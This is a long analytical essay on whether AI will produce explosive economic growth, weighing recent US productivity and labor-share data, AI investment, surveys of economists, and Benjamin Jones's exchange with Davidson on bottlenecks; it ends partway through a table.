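Official figures now cover several years of heavy spending on AI. The table uses data for American businesses outside farming from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The capital share for 2000 comes from the newsletter Popular Information, which cites the bureau.

| Quantity | Prediction | Earlier figure | Recent figure |
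|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of total factor productivity | Rises | 0.6% a year, 2007–2019 | 1.0% a year, 2019–2025; 0.8% in 2025 |
| Growth of output per hour | Rises | 1.5% a year, 2007–2019 | 2.2% a year since late 2019 |
| Growth of real hourly pay | Rises | 2.2% in 2024 | 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |
| Growth of capital minus growth of output | Positive and rising | 0.7 points a year, 1990–2000 | −0.1 points a year, 2019–2025 |
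| Share of income not paid to workers | Rises | 36.1% in early 2000 | 47.0% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Part of capital growth due to information equipment and software | Rises | 1.3 of 3.0 points in 2019 | 1.1 of 2.7 points in 2024 |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak period, but it is not fast by historical standards. Output per hour has grown since 2019 at exactly its average rate since 1947. It grew by 3.2 percent in 2024, 2.3 percent in 2025, and 2.1 percent in the latest four quarters. The estimate of 0.8 percent growth in total factor productivity in 2025 is probably slightly low, because the Bureau later raised its figures for growth in output per hour by 0.2 points. The annualized rate of 3.6 percent for the third quarter of 2026 is higher, but quarterly figures are unreliable. The Bureau has just revised the second-quarter rate from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

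Capital's share of income has moved the most. Workers received 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the smallest share since the series began in 1947. The remainder has risen by about 0.4 percentage points a year since 2000. At that pace, it would reach 75 percent, the tipping point in Davidson's Cobb–Douglas model, in the mid-2090s, close to the date from Nordhaus's extrapolations. Over the latest year, it rose about twice as fast, judging by the index in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). At that rate, it would reach 75 percent around 2060.

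One year is not enough to establish a new trend. The Bureau had earlier put labor's share for the second quarter at 52.8 percent, but the revised index implies about 53.4 percent. That revision is about two-thirds as large as the change over the latest year.

The cause of the fall in labor's share is also uncertain. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) notes that workers' bargaining position has worsened since the labor shortages of the pandemic. The income that does not go to workers also includes taxes on production and imports, so not all of it is income from capital. After removing these taxes, the data company Haver Analytics finds that labor's share fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022, but that a further fall caused by AI "hasn't happened yet." Its data end in early 2026, before most of the latest drop.

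### Investment in AI

The Bureau's detailed data on capital end in 2024, before the largest increases in AI investment. In 2025, investment in information technology equipment grew by 28 percent after inflation, compared with an average of 6 percent from 2010 to 2024, according to the wealth manager Carson Group's *AI Showed Up In A Big Way In 2025 GDP Data*. Investment in computers grew by 72 percent and in software by 14 percent. The largest cloud companies alone expected to invest about $646 billion in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which is roughly 2 percent of American GDP. The result of the test based on information capital has therefore very likely moved closer to Nordhaus's prediction since 2024.

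The quantity of capital as a whole has not. In 2025 it grew by 2.7 percent, almost the same as output. Fortune's figures for the last quarter of that year suggest a reason: investment in computers and communications equipment grew at a rate of 61 percent, while investment in other equipment fell at a rate of 17 percent. So far, Americans have changed what they invest in more than how quickly they accumulate capital. (The Bureau's estimate for 2025 uses only six broad types of asset instead of the usual 90, so it may miss part of the shift toward computers.)

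The evidence on prices is mixed. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) describes the AI boom as a case in which each generation of equipment is much cheaper and more powerful than the last, the kind of progress Nordhaus's model assumes. Specialized AI chips deliver far more computation per dollar than they did a few years ago, but the shortage of high-end memory chips puts upward pressure on costs. Computing equipment is also only part of the capital stock, and the test requires capital in general to get cheaper at an increasing rate.

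AI investment is already adding to GDP growth. Federal Reserve economists estimate that it accounted for about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). For the first three quarters of 2025, an analyst quoted by Fortune put the contribution at only 0.3 points of 2.5 percent growth. Such estimates depend on which spending counts as AI and how much of the equipment is imported, since GDP excludes imports.

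These contributions are not signs of the acceleration Nordhaus was looking for. A new data center adds to GDP while people are building it, whether or not the AI it runs ever makes anyone more productive. Investment must also keep rising to keep adding to growth, because spending the same amount every year adds nothing to the growth rate.

### Why a small sector growing fast proves little

The objection that no sector is growing by 30 percent is out of date. In *Measuring the AI economy*, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in both 2024 and 2025. AI companies' sales have also exceeded most forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, while expert forecasters had expected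 $90 billion by the end of the year.

A sector's contribution to growth is its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth rate. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so $100 billion is less than 0.1 percent of it. The next table assumes a starting share of 0.1 percent and growth of 3 percent a year in everything else.

| Yearly growth of the sector | Contribution to world growth in the first year | Share of the economy at which world growth passes 30% | Years until it reaches that share |
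|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0.04 points | 69% | 24 |
| 100% | 0.1 points | 28% | 9 |
| 200% | 0.2 points | 14% | 5 |

A sector that doubles every year barely affects world GDP at first, yet could produce explosive growth within a decade. Ordinary GDP growth today is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth in the 2030s or later. But this requires the sector to keep doubling until it is more than 500 times its original size. Most fast-growing industries slow down long before that, because they run out of customers or their products become so cheap that total spending on them stops rising. Spending on computers followed this course after about 2000.

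Revenue also overstates what AI companies add to the economy. They pay part of it to chip makers and power companies, whose output the statistics count separately, and some customers buy AI instead of something else. But revenue is better evidence than a benchmark score, because it shows that customers find the systems worth paying for. Davidson's suggestion that machine learning might be an early sign of an acceleration has more support now than when he made it, though AI could still become a large industry without ever transforming growth.

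### What national accounts may miss

The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, and they may not reflect how fast it is improving. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025. They find that this output, adjusted for quality, is growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the economist Timothy Taylor, attributes part of the gap between dollar output and quality-adjusted output to more efficient chips, which provide more computation per dollar. Better algorithms also get more out of the same computation, and Korinek and McKelvey consider this the largest source of growth.

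How much this would add to GDP depends on the prices used to value it. If spending grew by 140 percent, the sector produced about $104 billion of output in 2024. A 27-fold increase valued at 2024 prices would add about 9 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2025. Valued at 2025 prices, which are more than 90 percent lower, the same increase would add only 0.8 points. American statisticians use a kind of average of the two methods, which gives about 5 points before subtracting whatever the accounts already include.

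This is an upper estimate of hidden growth. It treats AI as something people consume directly, although companies use much of it to make other things. Those uses add to GDP only if the companies produce more or better goods. The estimate also assumes that a quality-adjusted unit of AI is worth as much to the last user as to the first. If people use most of the extra computation for tasks they hardly value, the output that matters for living standards has risen much less than 27-fold.

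Useful technology can also take a long time to affect output, so disappointing statistics are compatible with optimism about a technology. Davidson cites a 2017 paper in which Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors argue that economic effects may lag decades behind what the best technology makes possible. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later described a "productivity J-curve." Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units of output and assigns 10 workers to redesign its operations around AI. Measured output falls to 90, so productivity appears to fall by 10 percent, even though the redesign is a valuable investment that the accounts don't record. When the new system starts to work, measured productivity rises faster than true productivity, because the accounts also don't count the earlier redesign as an input.

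This could well be happening now. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37 percent of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. But *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) notes that surveys find most use is still shallow, and that experiments usually measure how quickly someone finishes a single task, not how much a whole firm produces. It concludes that the economy is in a "buildout phase."

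Supporters of the J-curve argument can use it to explain away almost any disappointing figure unless they say when the gains should appear. Official statistics can also miss only so much growth. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year while official figures showed 2 percent, those figures would miss almost a third of all output after five years. Statisticians might overlook free services and better software, so they could miss a modest acceleration, but they would notice explosive growth in physical goods such as houses, cars and meals.

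Comparing industries may reveal an effect of AI sooner than national totals would. Soto and colleagues sort industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Output per hour has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but the trends in all three have changed little over time. If AI were already raising productivity substantially, the most exposed industries should be pulling ahead faster than before. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, find some evidence that AI raises productivity in the industries that use it, but the result is not robust to changes in their model.

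Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in his newsletter, Import AI, that most economic data show "nothing especially unusual", but he finds this impossible to reconcile with what the technology can do. AI's capabilities are real, but they don't show how soon economic output will respond. Nordhaus's tests measure that response, and most still give the same result as in 2014.

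## What surveys of economists say about future growth

Economists who forecast growth over the whole century expect far less than 30 percent a year. Davidson thinks the best evidence of this is a survey in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018). (Nordhaus also devised the seven tests in the previous section.) The researchers wanted the forecasts for climate policy, since a richer world is likely to emit more carbon dioxide.

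### The 2018 survey

A panel of economists nominated experts for their contributions to growth research, their knowledge of the data and their regional expertise. Christensen and colleagues chose those with the most nominations, and 16 took part, according to ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth and its potential climate effects*. Each expert forecast average yearly growth in income per person from 2010 to 2050 and from 2010 to 2100, for the world, the United States, China and three groups of countries sorted by income.

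For each forecast, the experts gave their 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. A 90th percentile of 4 percent means the expert sees a one-in-ten chance of growth above 4 percent. Christensen and colleagues warned the experts that people are usually overconfident and gave them three practice questions.

They then averaged the answers for each percentile, leaving out the most extreme, and fitted a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the results. For world growth to 2100, the curve has a mean of 2.06 percent a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. The experts' combined 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.60 and 3.47 percent, and no expert's 90th percentile was above 6 percent. Under this curve, the chance that growth averages more than 6 percent is about 1 in 4,600, and an average of 30 percent would be about 25 standard deviations above the mean.

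Christensen and colleagues considered this range wide. *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), the University of Illinois's announcement of the study, reports a probability of more than 35 percent that emissions concentrations will exceed the most severe scenario then available. Nordhaus commented that the uncertainties are "much greater than people realize." The 90th percentile is also higher than any growth-model forecast Davidson found.

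### What the survey can show about extreme growth

Davidson gives several reasons not to rely heavily on the survey. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specializing in it. The survey didn't mention AI or ask about extreme outcomes. It also gave the experts no data from before 1900. They saw growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, according to slides from the Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015), which describe the survey while it was under way. Finally, people tend to give ranges that are too narrow, even when warned about this.

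In the slides, the curve fitted to one expert's answers has a standard deviation of only 0.17 percentage points, which implies 80 percent confidence that growth will average between 2.1 and 2.6 percent for ninety years. It is hard to see what could justify such precision. Another expert's curve gives a range from about −2.2 to 3.4 percent.

The survey also asked for no percentile above the 90th, so an expert who saw an 8 percent chance of explosive growth could have given the same answers as one who saw none. Any estimate of the chance of growth beyond that percentile comes from the bell curve rather than from the experts' answers.

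The experts were also forecasting average growth over ninety years, which can stay low even if growth booms near the end. If income per person grows by 2 percent a year until 2090 and then by 30 percent for ten years, the average is only 4.8 percent. Davidson writes that any expert who gave explosive growth more than a 10 percent chance would have shown this in their 90th-percentile forecast. That is true of an early explosion, since 30 percent growth from 2060 onward would raise the average to 13.6 percent, but not quite true of one that begins near the end of the century.

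These are good reasons to doubt that the survey can distinguish a negligible chance of explosive growth from a small one, but they don't show that the experts were wrong. The experts were free to consider AI, and their low self-rated expertise is a reason to widen their range, not to raise the middle of it. Davidson himself calls the survey the most compelling evidence against explosive growth that the standard story offers. A 30 percent chance of explosive growth, spread over the century, would be hard to reconcile with their answers, even allowing for booms that start late in the century.

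### Forecasts that rule out acceleration

The experts could also draw on published forecasts, most of which use one of two methods. The first is statistical. It describes growth in each period as

growth = μ + u

where μ is a constant and u is a fluctuation that averages zero in the long run. Growth can stay above or below μ for decades, but it always tends to return. If growth had risen from 1 to 2 to 3 percent in successive periods, a model of this kind would still look for a single long-run rate, probably near 2 percent.

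In the two studies of this type that Davidson examined, average growth to 2100 is about 2 percent, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. Such a model can produce explosive growth only if the underlying average growth rate has been enormous all along and bad luck has kept actual growth far below it for more than a century.

Some statistical models are more flexible, such as the one in Müller and Watson's *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction* (2016), which forecasts American growth up to 75 years ahead and allows the average rate to drift in either direction. In Roodman's model, by contrast, the growth rate rises because the economy has become larger. Davidson suspects that a statistical model with a parameter for acceleration, fitted to data since 1900, would give a small chance of explosive growth, though a larger one than existing models give.

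The second method uses a production function like those in the first section. Forecasters take population projections from the United Nations and usually assume that frontier technology will keep improving at its recent average rate. Most of these forecasts put growth in income per person at 1 to 3 percent a year. Because forecasters choose the rate of technological progress, they cannot use the model to find out whether it will rise. In a few models, more university education speeds up technological progress, but the effect is moderate and has a limit.

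Both methods are sensible for forecasts over a few decades, but they assume that the twentieth-century growth pattern will continue, so they can't be used to judge whether it will end. If the 16 experts relied on them, the survey results partly repeat that assumption instead of independently supporting it.

A later project combined statistics with expert judgment but had a similar limitation. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) uses projections of income per person to the year 2300, with median growth of 0.88 percent a year and a 5 to 95 percent range of 0.17 to 2.7 percent. An appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon* explains that the simulations behind these projections limit how far any country's income can rise or fall. The limits come from historical data and from a survey of experts whose answers imply growth between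 −0.88 and 5.1 percent a year. The simulations replace any value outside these limits with the nearest limit. This affects less than 1 percent of the values at each end, but the highest values are the ones relevant to explosive growth.

### What economists expect from AI

More recent surveys include direct questions about AI. In 2025, the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center asked its panels of American and European economists whether AI would cause "a substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. The center's *AI and Growth* gives the results, weighted by each economist's confidence.

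| Answer | American panel | European panel |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 4% | 2% |
| Agree | 42% | 42% |
| Uncertain | 47% | 50% |
| Disagree | 8% | 6% |

Nearly half of each panel expected a substantial increase, but the poll did not define "substantial." An economist who expected 3 percent growth and one who expected 30 percent could both have agreed, so the poll is weak evidence about Davidson's forecast. Comments the Kent Clark Center published with the European results suggest that economists had fairly small numbers in mind. Olivier Blanchard thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. Ricardo Reis expected 0.6 to 1.3 points and called this significant. In the American poll, Daron Acemoglu disagreed because applications that could raise productivity substantially did not yet exist and organizations would need time to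 adopt them.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more detailed survey, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). They took eight hours on average to complete the survey. Open Philanthropy funded it.

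Respondents forecast US GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, first based on their own expectations about AI and then under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. All three scenarios assume AI does these things as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

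The rapid scenario is therefore close to Davidson's AI robots and probably goes beyond his virtual worker. The table shows the median forecasts for 2045–2049. The last column gives the range from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile.

| Group | Number of people | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Expected growth | Growth if progress is rapid | Range if progress is rapid |
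|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 401 | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Even without it, their forecast of 2.5 percent growth is well above the official projections of 1.3 and 1.6 percent Karger and colleagues found for the same years.

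The sample has weaknesses. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3 percent completed the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the participants as "leading economists," but only two of the 69 came from the group the researchers had selected as well known. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results.

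### Whether asking about AI closes the gap

Comparing the medians hides the disagreement between Davidson and the economists, which is about the chance of extremely fast growth. Davidson's median forecast is also ordinary growth, because he gives about a 65 percent probability to futures in which growth never rises much.

Even when the economists assume rapid AI progress, their median 90th percentile forecast is 7 percent growth, so a typical economist sees at most a one-in-ten chance of faster growth. The AI experts' figure is higher, at 9.3 percent, but still less than a third of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The survey covered only US growth, and its forecasts stop in 2049. But in the rapid scenario, the technology exists by 2030, and Davidson considered 20 years a cautious allowance for the time between the arrival of a virtual worker and explosive growth. If he is right,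 growth in the late 2040s should already be far above 7 percent.

Some respondents do expect growth closer to what Davidson describes. When Karger and colleagues combined the individual forecasts into one distribution for each group, they counted any growth rate above 10 percent as 10 percent. The AI experts' distribution for the rapid scenario reaches this cap at the 90th percentile, and some of those experts forecast growth well above 10 percent. Because of the cap, the combined distributions can't show how much probability anyone gives to 30 percent growth.

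The economists' median forecast rises by one percentage point when they assume rapid AI progress instead of relying on their own expectations, so the failure to mention AI in 2018 explains only a small part of the gap. The survey predates much of the progress of 2026, but that matters little for forecasts that already assume far more capable AI.

The economists attributed their modest forecasts mostly to slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, an aging population, trade wars, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a rich country. Some thought that rapid progress could reduce GDP by causing unrest or driving people out of work. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh such obstacles.

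Their other answers fit an ordinary growth model in which technology improves faster but people remain essential, which suggests that most economists were not imagining an economy run by machines. If progress is rapid, they expect 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62.6 percent in early 2025. They also expect total factor productivity to grow by 2.5 percent a year. With a capital share of 0.3 and a constant workforce, the formula from the first section gives output growth of 2.5/0.7, or about 3.6 percent a year, almost exactly their GDP forecast.

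In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that published growth forecasts vary widely largely because AI researchers expect AI that can do almost any intellectual task, while most economists do not. Karger and colleagues, by contrast, find that most of their respondents' disagreement about long-run growth comes from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not of how soon it will arrive. The table is consistent with this, since economists and AI experts give moderate or rapid progress nearly the same probability, but their growth forecasts under rapid progress differ by almost two percentage points. Both explanations could be correct, because published forecasts often assume a particular level of AI, whereas Karger and colleagues asked everyone about the same levels.

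However, the survey specified only what AI could do, and respondents were told that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties might delay its use. The growth models behind Davidson's argument assume that machines have already replaced workers throughout production and research. The economists' answers are evidence that this replacement would take longer than Davidson expects. To learn whether they also reject his view of what would follow, researchers would have to ask them how fast an economy would grow once machines did nearly all the work.

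## Benjamin Jones's review and Davidson's reply

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, was one of the report's reviewers. He studies innovation and was once a senior economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, according to AI Frontiers' *Benjamin Jones*. He, Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones had developed the task-based model that Davidson used to study bottlenecks.

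Jones called the report balanced and admirably clear, and particularly valued its account of how accumulable inputs drive growth. But he thought 30 percent growth by 2100 was substantially less likely than the report's estimate implied. He judged such growth "very unlikely" and declined to give a probability. Davidson replied, Jones answered, and Davidson replied again.

### Ratios or percentage points

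Jones agreed that growth has accelerated enormously, citing an argument from a 1997 article by the economist Lant Pritchett that doesn't rely on ancient statistics. People cannot survive below a certain income, and average American income is now about 100 times that minimum. If income per person had always grown by 2 percent a year, it would have been at the minimum about 230 years ago and below it earlier, so nobody could have lived before then. Income growth must therefore have been close to zero for most of history.

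Davidson had argued that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, it could rise tenfold again. Jones objected that this ratio depends heavily on the starting rate, which was low and uncertain, while the increase in percentage points hardly depends on it. The table shows what each measure implies if the past acceleration repeats.

| Growth before the acceleration to 3% | Ratio | Next growth rate if the ratio repeats | Next growth rate if the increase in points repeats |
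|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10 | 30% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 90% | 5.9% |
| 0.03% | 100 | 300% | 6.0% |
| 0% | Infinite | Infinite | 6.0% |

Jones concluded that history shows growth can rise by about three percentage points. Nobody has ever seen it rise by anything like 30.

Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive and said this made him less inclined to rely on it. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, so nobody should rule out another tenfold rise. The other answers that growth has risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3 percent growth would be crazy because the economy would double every 25 years. The first economist would have been right. Davidson claimed only that the ratio is a good answer to someone who dismisses 30 percent growth out of hand.

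It is a good answer to that person. The example shows that counting in percentage points can fail badly, but it doesn't show that using ratios gives better predictions. An economist could have used the same argument in 1900 to expect another tenfold rise, which still hasn't happened.

Davidson also proposed using only growth rates that lasted while world output doubled several times. This excludes a rate of zero, which would make the ratio infinite. But in Roodman's data, output doubled eight or nine times between 5000 BCE and 1820, a growth rate of about 0.09 percent a year. That rate easily meets the rule and gives a ratio of more than 30, so the rule doesn't establish that the right ratio is ten.

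### A thousandfold rise in 25 years

Jones wrote that 30 percent growth would make people about 1,000 times richer after 25 years. (He assumed that income doubles every two and a half years. At exactly 30 percent growth, people would be about 700 times richer.) Since American income is now about 100 times the survival minimum, he concluded that those 25 years would have to contain ten times all the gains in human history, which include airplanes, skyscrapers, open-heart surgery and smartphones.

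The figure of ten comes from dividing the thousandfold rise by the hundredfold one, which is an odd way to compare them. A hundredfold rise is between six and seven doublings, and a thousandfold rise is about ten. The 25 years would therefore contain about one and a half times as much growth as all of history if growth is measured in doublings, and about 1,000 times as much if it is measured in dollars. Jones is right by either measure that such growth is far outside human experience.

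Davidson replied that income per person leaves out much of the early progress, which went into feeding more people. He preferred to say that ten years of 30 percent growth would bring as much progress as the last hundred years, when growth was 3 percent. (The exact equivalent is 89 years.) Jones called this a fair point.

### Whether everyone could live like today's rich

Jones had said it is hard to imagine what an economy 1,000 times as productive would make. Davidson answered that some people already consume on nearly that scale. A few spend more than $1 million a year, while output per person worldwide was about $10,000 by his figure. If AI let everyone consume as much as those people do, world output per person would rise a hundredfold, which over 18 years is growth of about 30 percent a year. If everyone could match people who spend $10 million or $100 million a year, it could rise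 1,000 or 10,000 times. Davidson thought the hundredfold rise would not need much new infrastructure.

He is right that growth of this size does not require goods nobody has thought of. His claim about infrastructure is much weaker. People who spend $1 million a year buy large houses in desirable places, frequent flights and many hours of other people's work. Supplying these to everyone would take vastly more buildings, aircraft and energy. A hundredfold rise would also exceed the 67-fold limit that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated from current land use. A household can employ five full-time staff only because most households employ none, so machines would have to do that work. Some luxuries, such as a house on a famous beach, are expensive because they are scarce.

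Jones raised a different objection, that spreading existing living standards depends on poor countries catching up, whereas he had understood the report to be about growth at the technological frontier. Average income in the United States is around 100 times that of the poorest countries, even though the technology already exists. Economists usually attribute this gap to weak property rights, corruption, political instability and civil conflict, and Jones saw no argument that AI would solve these problems. Inequality within rich countries has also lasted a long time, and he asked how AI would end poverty in the United States.

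In his second reply, Davidson granted that governance matters but argued that part of the gap comes from skills, which AI could supply directly. He believed that scores on cognitive tests explain much of the variation in income between countries. Skilled people who move to poor countries usually earn nearly as much there as they would in a rich country. Their salaries are weak evidence of what would happen if skill became abundant. A foreign engineer may earn a lot in a poor country because engineers are scarce there, and a million virtual engineers would lower the price of engineering.

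Catch-up growth would also end quickly. American output per person is a little less than six times the world average, so world output could grow by 30 percent a year for less than seven years before every country reached the American level. Any further growth would have to include the rich countries, where Jones's doubts about the frontier apply.

### New equipment and the people who would resist it

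To double productivity every two and a half years, firms would almost certainly need new kinds of equipment. The change from horses to airplanes required airports, supply chains and pilots, and left little use for stables and coach drivers. Jones imagined that the next change might be to underground trains that cross the United States in a minute. Even if engineers knew how to build them, someone would still have to dig the tunnels, and airlines and their workers would lose their livelihoods.

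Adding new capital would be a larger and more difficult part of this task than replacing old equipment. If the capital stock grew by 30 percent a year, today's capital would make up about 7 percent of it after ten years, even if nobody scrapped anything.

The political obstacle is that airlines and pilots would try to block a technology that made their aircraft and skills worthless. Governments already struggle to deal with displaced workers at ordinary rates of growth. Jones added that most people live in countries that have failed to put existing technology to use, where consumption is 5 to 20 times lower than in frontier countries, and in some cases 100 times lower.

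Davidson replied by listing services that need little new infrastructure. If AI without a body could learn as well as the best people, which he called a very strong assumption, it could become expert in medicine, law, teaching, therapy, programming and business advice. Companies could run as many copies as they wanted. Where the law required a qualified person, the AI could do most of the work and the person could approve it. AI could also guide plumbers and factory workers on the job. Because wages differ greatly with skill, Davidson expected such guidance to make the average worker much more productive.

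Jones doubted that this would avoid resistance, since doctors and lawyers would fight their own replacement. Government services are a large part of the economy, and he thought it unlikely that a government would soon dismiss nearly all of its employees, many of whom belong to powerful unions. If a qualified person still had to do part of the job, that part would limit how much the AI could add. Davidson agreed that politics could delay growth significantly, but he did not think it could prevent explosive growth permanently. As he argues in the report, one region that allowed automation would be enough for explosive growth to occur.

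Jones's *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes how English farm laborers rioted in 1830 against threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. The laborers destroyed equipment, burned buildings and threatened landowners. Few of them owned land, and none could vote. Places where laborers could find other jobs had few riots or none.

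Mechanized farming spread despite the riots. But if resistance depends on how fast people lose their jobs and whether they can find others, Davidson's scenario would provoke a great deal of it. Machines would take over nearly all work within a few decades, leaving people few other jobs to move to. In many countries these people could also vote, unlike the laborers of 1830.

### Automating a task and doing more of it

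Jones's main reason for doubt was the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts toward whatever people have not learned to do better. His favorite example is a combine harvester that harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in Illinois in 2018. Farming is now only a couple of percent of GDP, so even such a machine adds little to total output. In his AI Frontiers essay, he notes that corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs $4. If harvesting became free, the chips would be at most 2.5 percent cheaper.

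Computing has improved by more than 30 percent a year for decades without speeding up growth, so Jones argued that AI would have to do something no earlier technology has done.

He also raised a problem that is mostly missing from the growth models. The models assume that once machines can do a task, adding machines will get more of it done. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town sooner and could cause traffic jams. Travel is limited by speed, so large gains would require a new kind of vehicle. Jones thought the same was true of mending a broken bone or eating a good meal. These exceptions matter because transportation, health care and restaurants are all large industries.

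This objection is strong against models in which growth comes only from accumulating machines. It is weaker if AI also speeds up invention. It also leaves out some of the gain from automation, since passengers who no longer drive can do something else with their time. And people could become much richer without traveling any faster if they valued other goods enough. How far other goods can make up for slow travel again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

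Jones calculated that if AI did half of the economy's tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson took σ to be two-thirds, which he understood to be a standard value, and found that income would quadruple. At 30 percent annual growth, the first gain would take about a year and a half, and the second a little over five years. Jones did not state his value of σ, but his result follows from a σ of about 0.37 if those tasks now receive half of all spending, or 0.5 if they receive a third.

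Davidson and Jones also disagreed about when the Baumol effect would become important. Davidson expected a large rise in output first, because first-rate expertise is scarce. Jones saw no reason for a delay, since prices fall as soon as quantities rise. He is right about prices, but falling prices do not cancel the gain in output, as his own 50 percent figure shows.

Davidson last replied on this point that a growing population of AIs could turn to whatever people still valued. If nobody wanted more legal advice, AIs could develop treatments that let people live for 1,000 years, or design robots for construction and control them remotely. This would relieve one bottleneck after another, provided AIs could find and remove each new one quickly.

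### Research that has to wait for experiments

Faster invention would answer the objection about travel, but Jones doubted that thinking alone could speed up invention. Any set of facts is compatible with infinitely many theories, just as infinitely many curves pass through the same points. Scientists need new facts to choose among them, and surprising results have often overturned the simplest explanation. Jones wrote that if an AI needed a bigger Large Hadron Collider to test its theories, the result would take quite a while.

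Davidson did not take up this objection in the exchange, although his report lists physical experiments among the possible limits on growth.

Recent AI tools for science support both sides. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) discussed two systems from Google DeepMind. GNoME predicts which materials are stable and has proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Jones took these as evidence that AI can be creative, partly because it can combine far more knowledge than any one person could learn. But someone still has to make the materials and find uses for them, and a protein's shape is only an early step toward a drug. AI could make experiments a larger part of the remaining work by producing more ideas than laboratories can test.

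Jones expects AI to help most where researchers already do everything on a computer, as in software and the design of algorithms.

### How long the growth would have to last

Jones and Davidson came closest to agreeing on how long 30 percent growth could last. Jones pointed out that a century of it would multiply income per person by 250 billion, which he considered a singularity in practice. He said that if Davidson meant a limited period, such as a decade, "things seem more plausible." Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts, but he thought it could last longer if consumption by AIs and robots also counted.

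This concession matters because a single decade of growth above 30 percent would meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth. But Jones said only that a decade was more plausible than a century, and he did not withdraw his judgment that 30 percent growth was very unlikely. Davidson accepted that bottlenecks would eventually slow an economy in which AI supplied only services.

### Jones's later work on AI and research

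In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) turned the argument about bottlenecks into a model of research that resembles the task-based model of the economy, with research tasks in place of production tasks. Citing Davidson's report among other works, he defined AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. He had criticized this kind of ratio before, but here he used it as a definition, not as evidence that such a rise is possible.

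The model gives an upper limit on how much AI could speed up research with a fixed budget. Let s be the share of research spending that now goes to equipment and everything else besides staff, and h the fraction of today's human tasks that people would still do. If machines became infinitely productive at all the other tasks, progress would be faster by a factor of

[1 / (h(1 − s))]^(1/(1−σ))

Jones sets s at one-third and mostly uses a σ of 0.5. The last column of the table uses the value Davidson preferred for the economy as a whole.

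| Human research tasks that people still do | Largest possible speedup if σ = 0.5 | Largest possible speedup if σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
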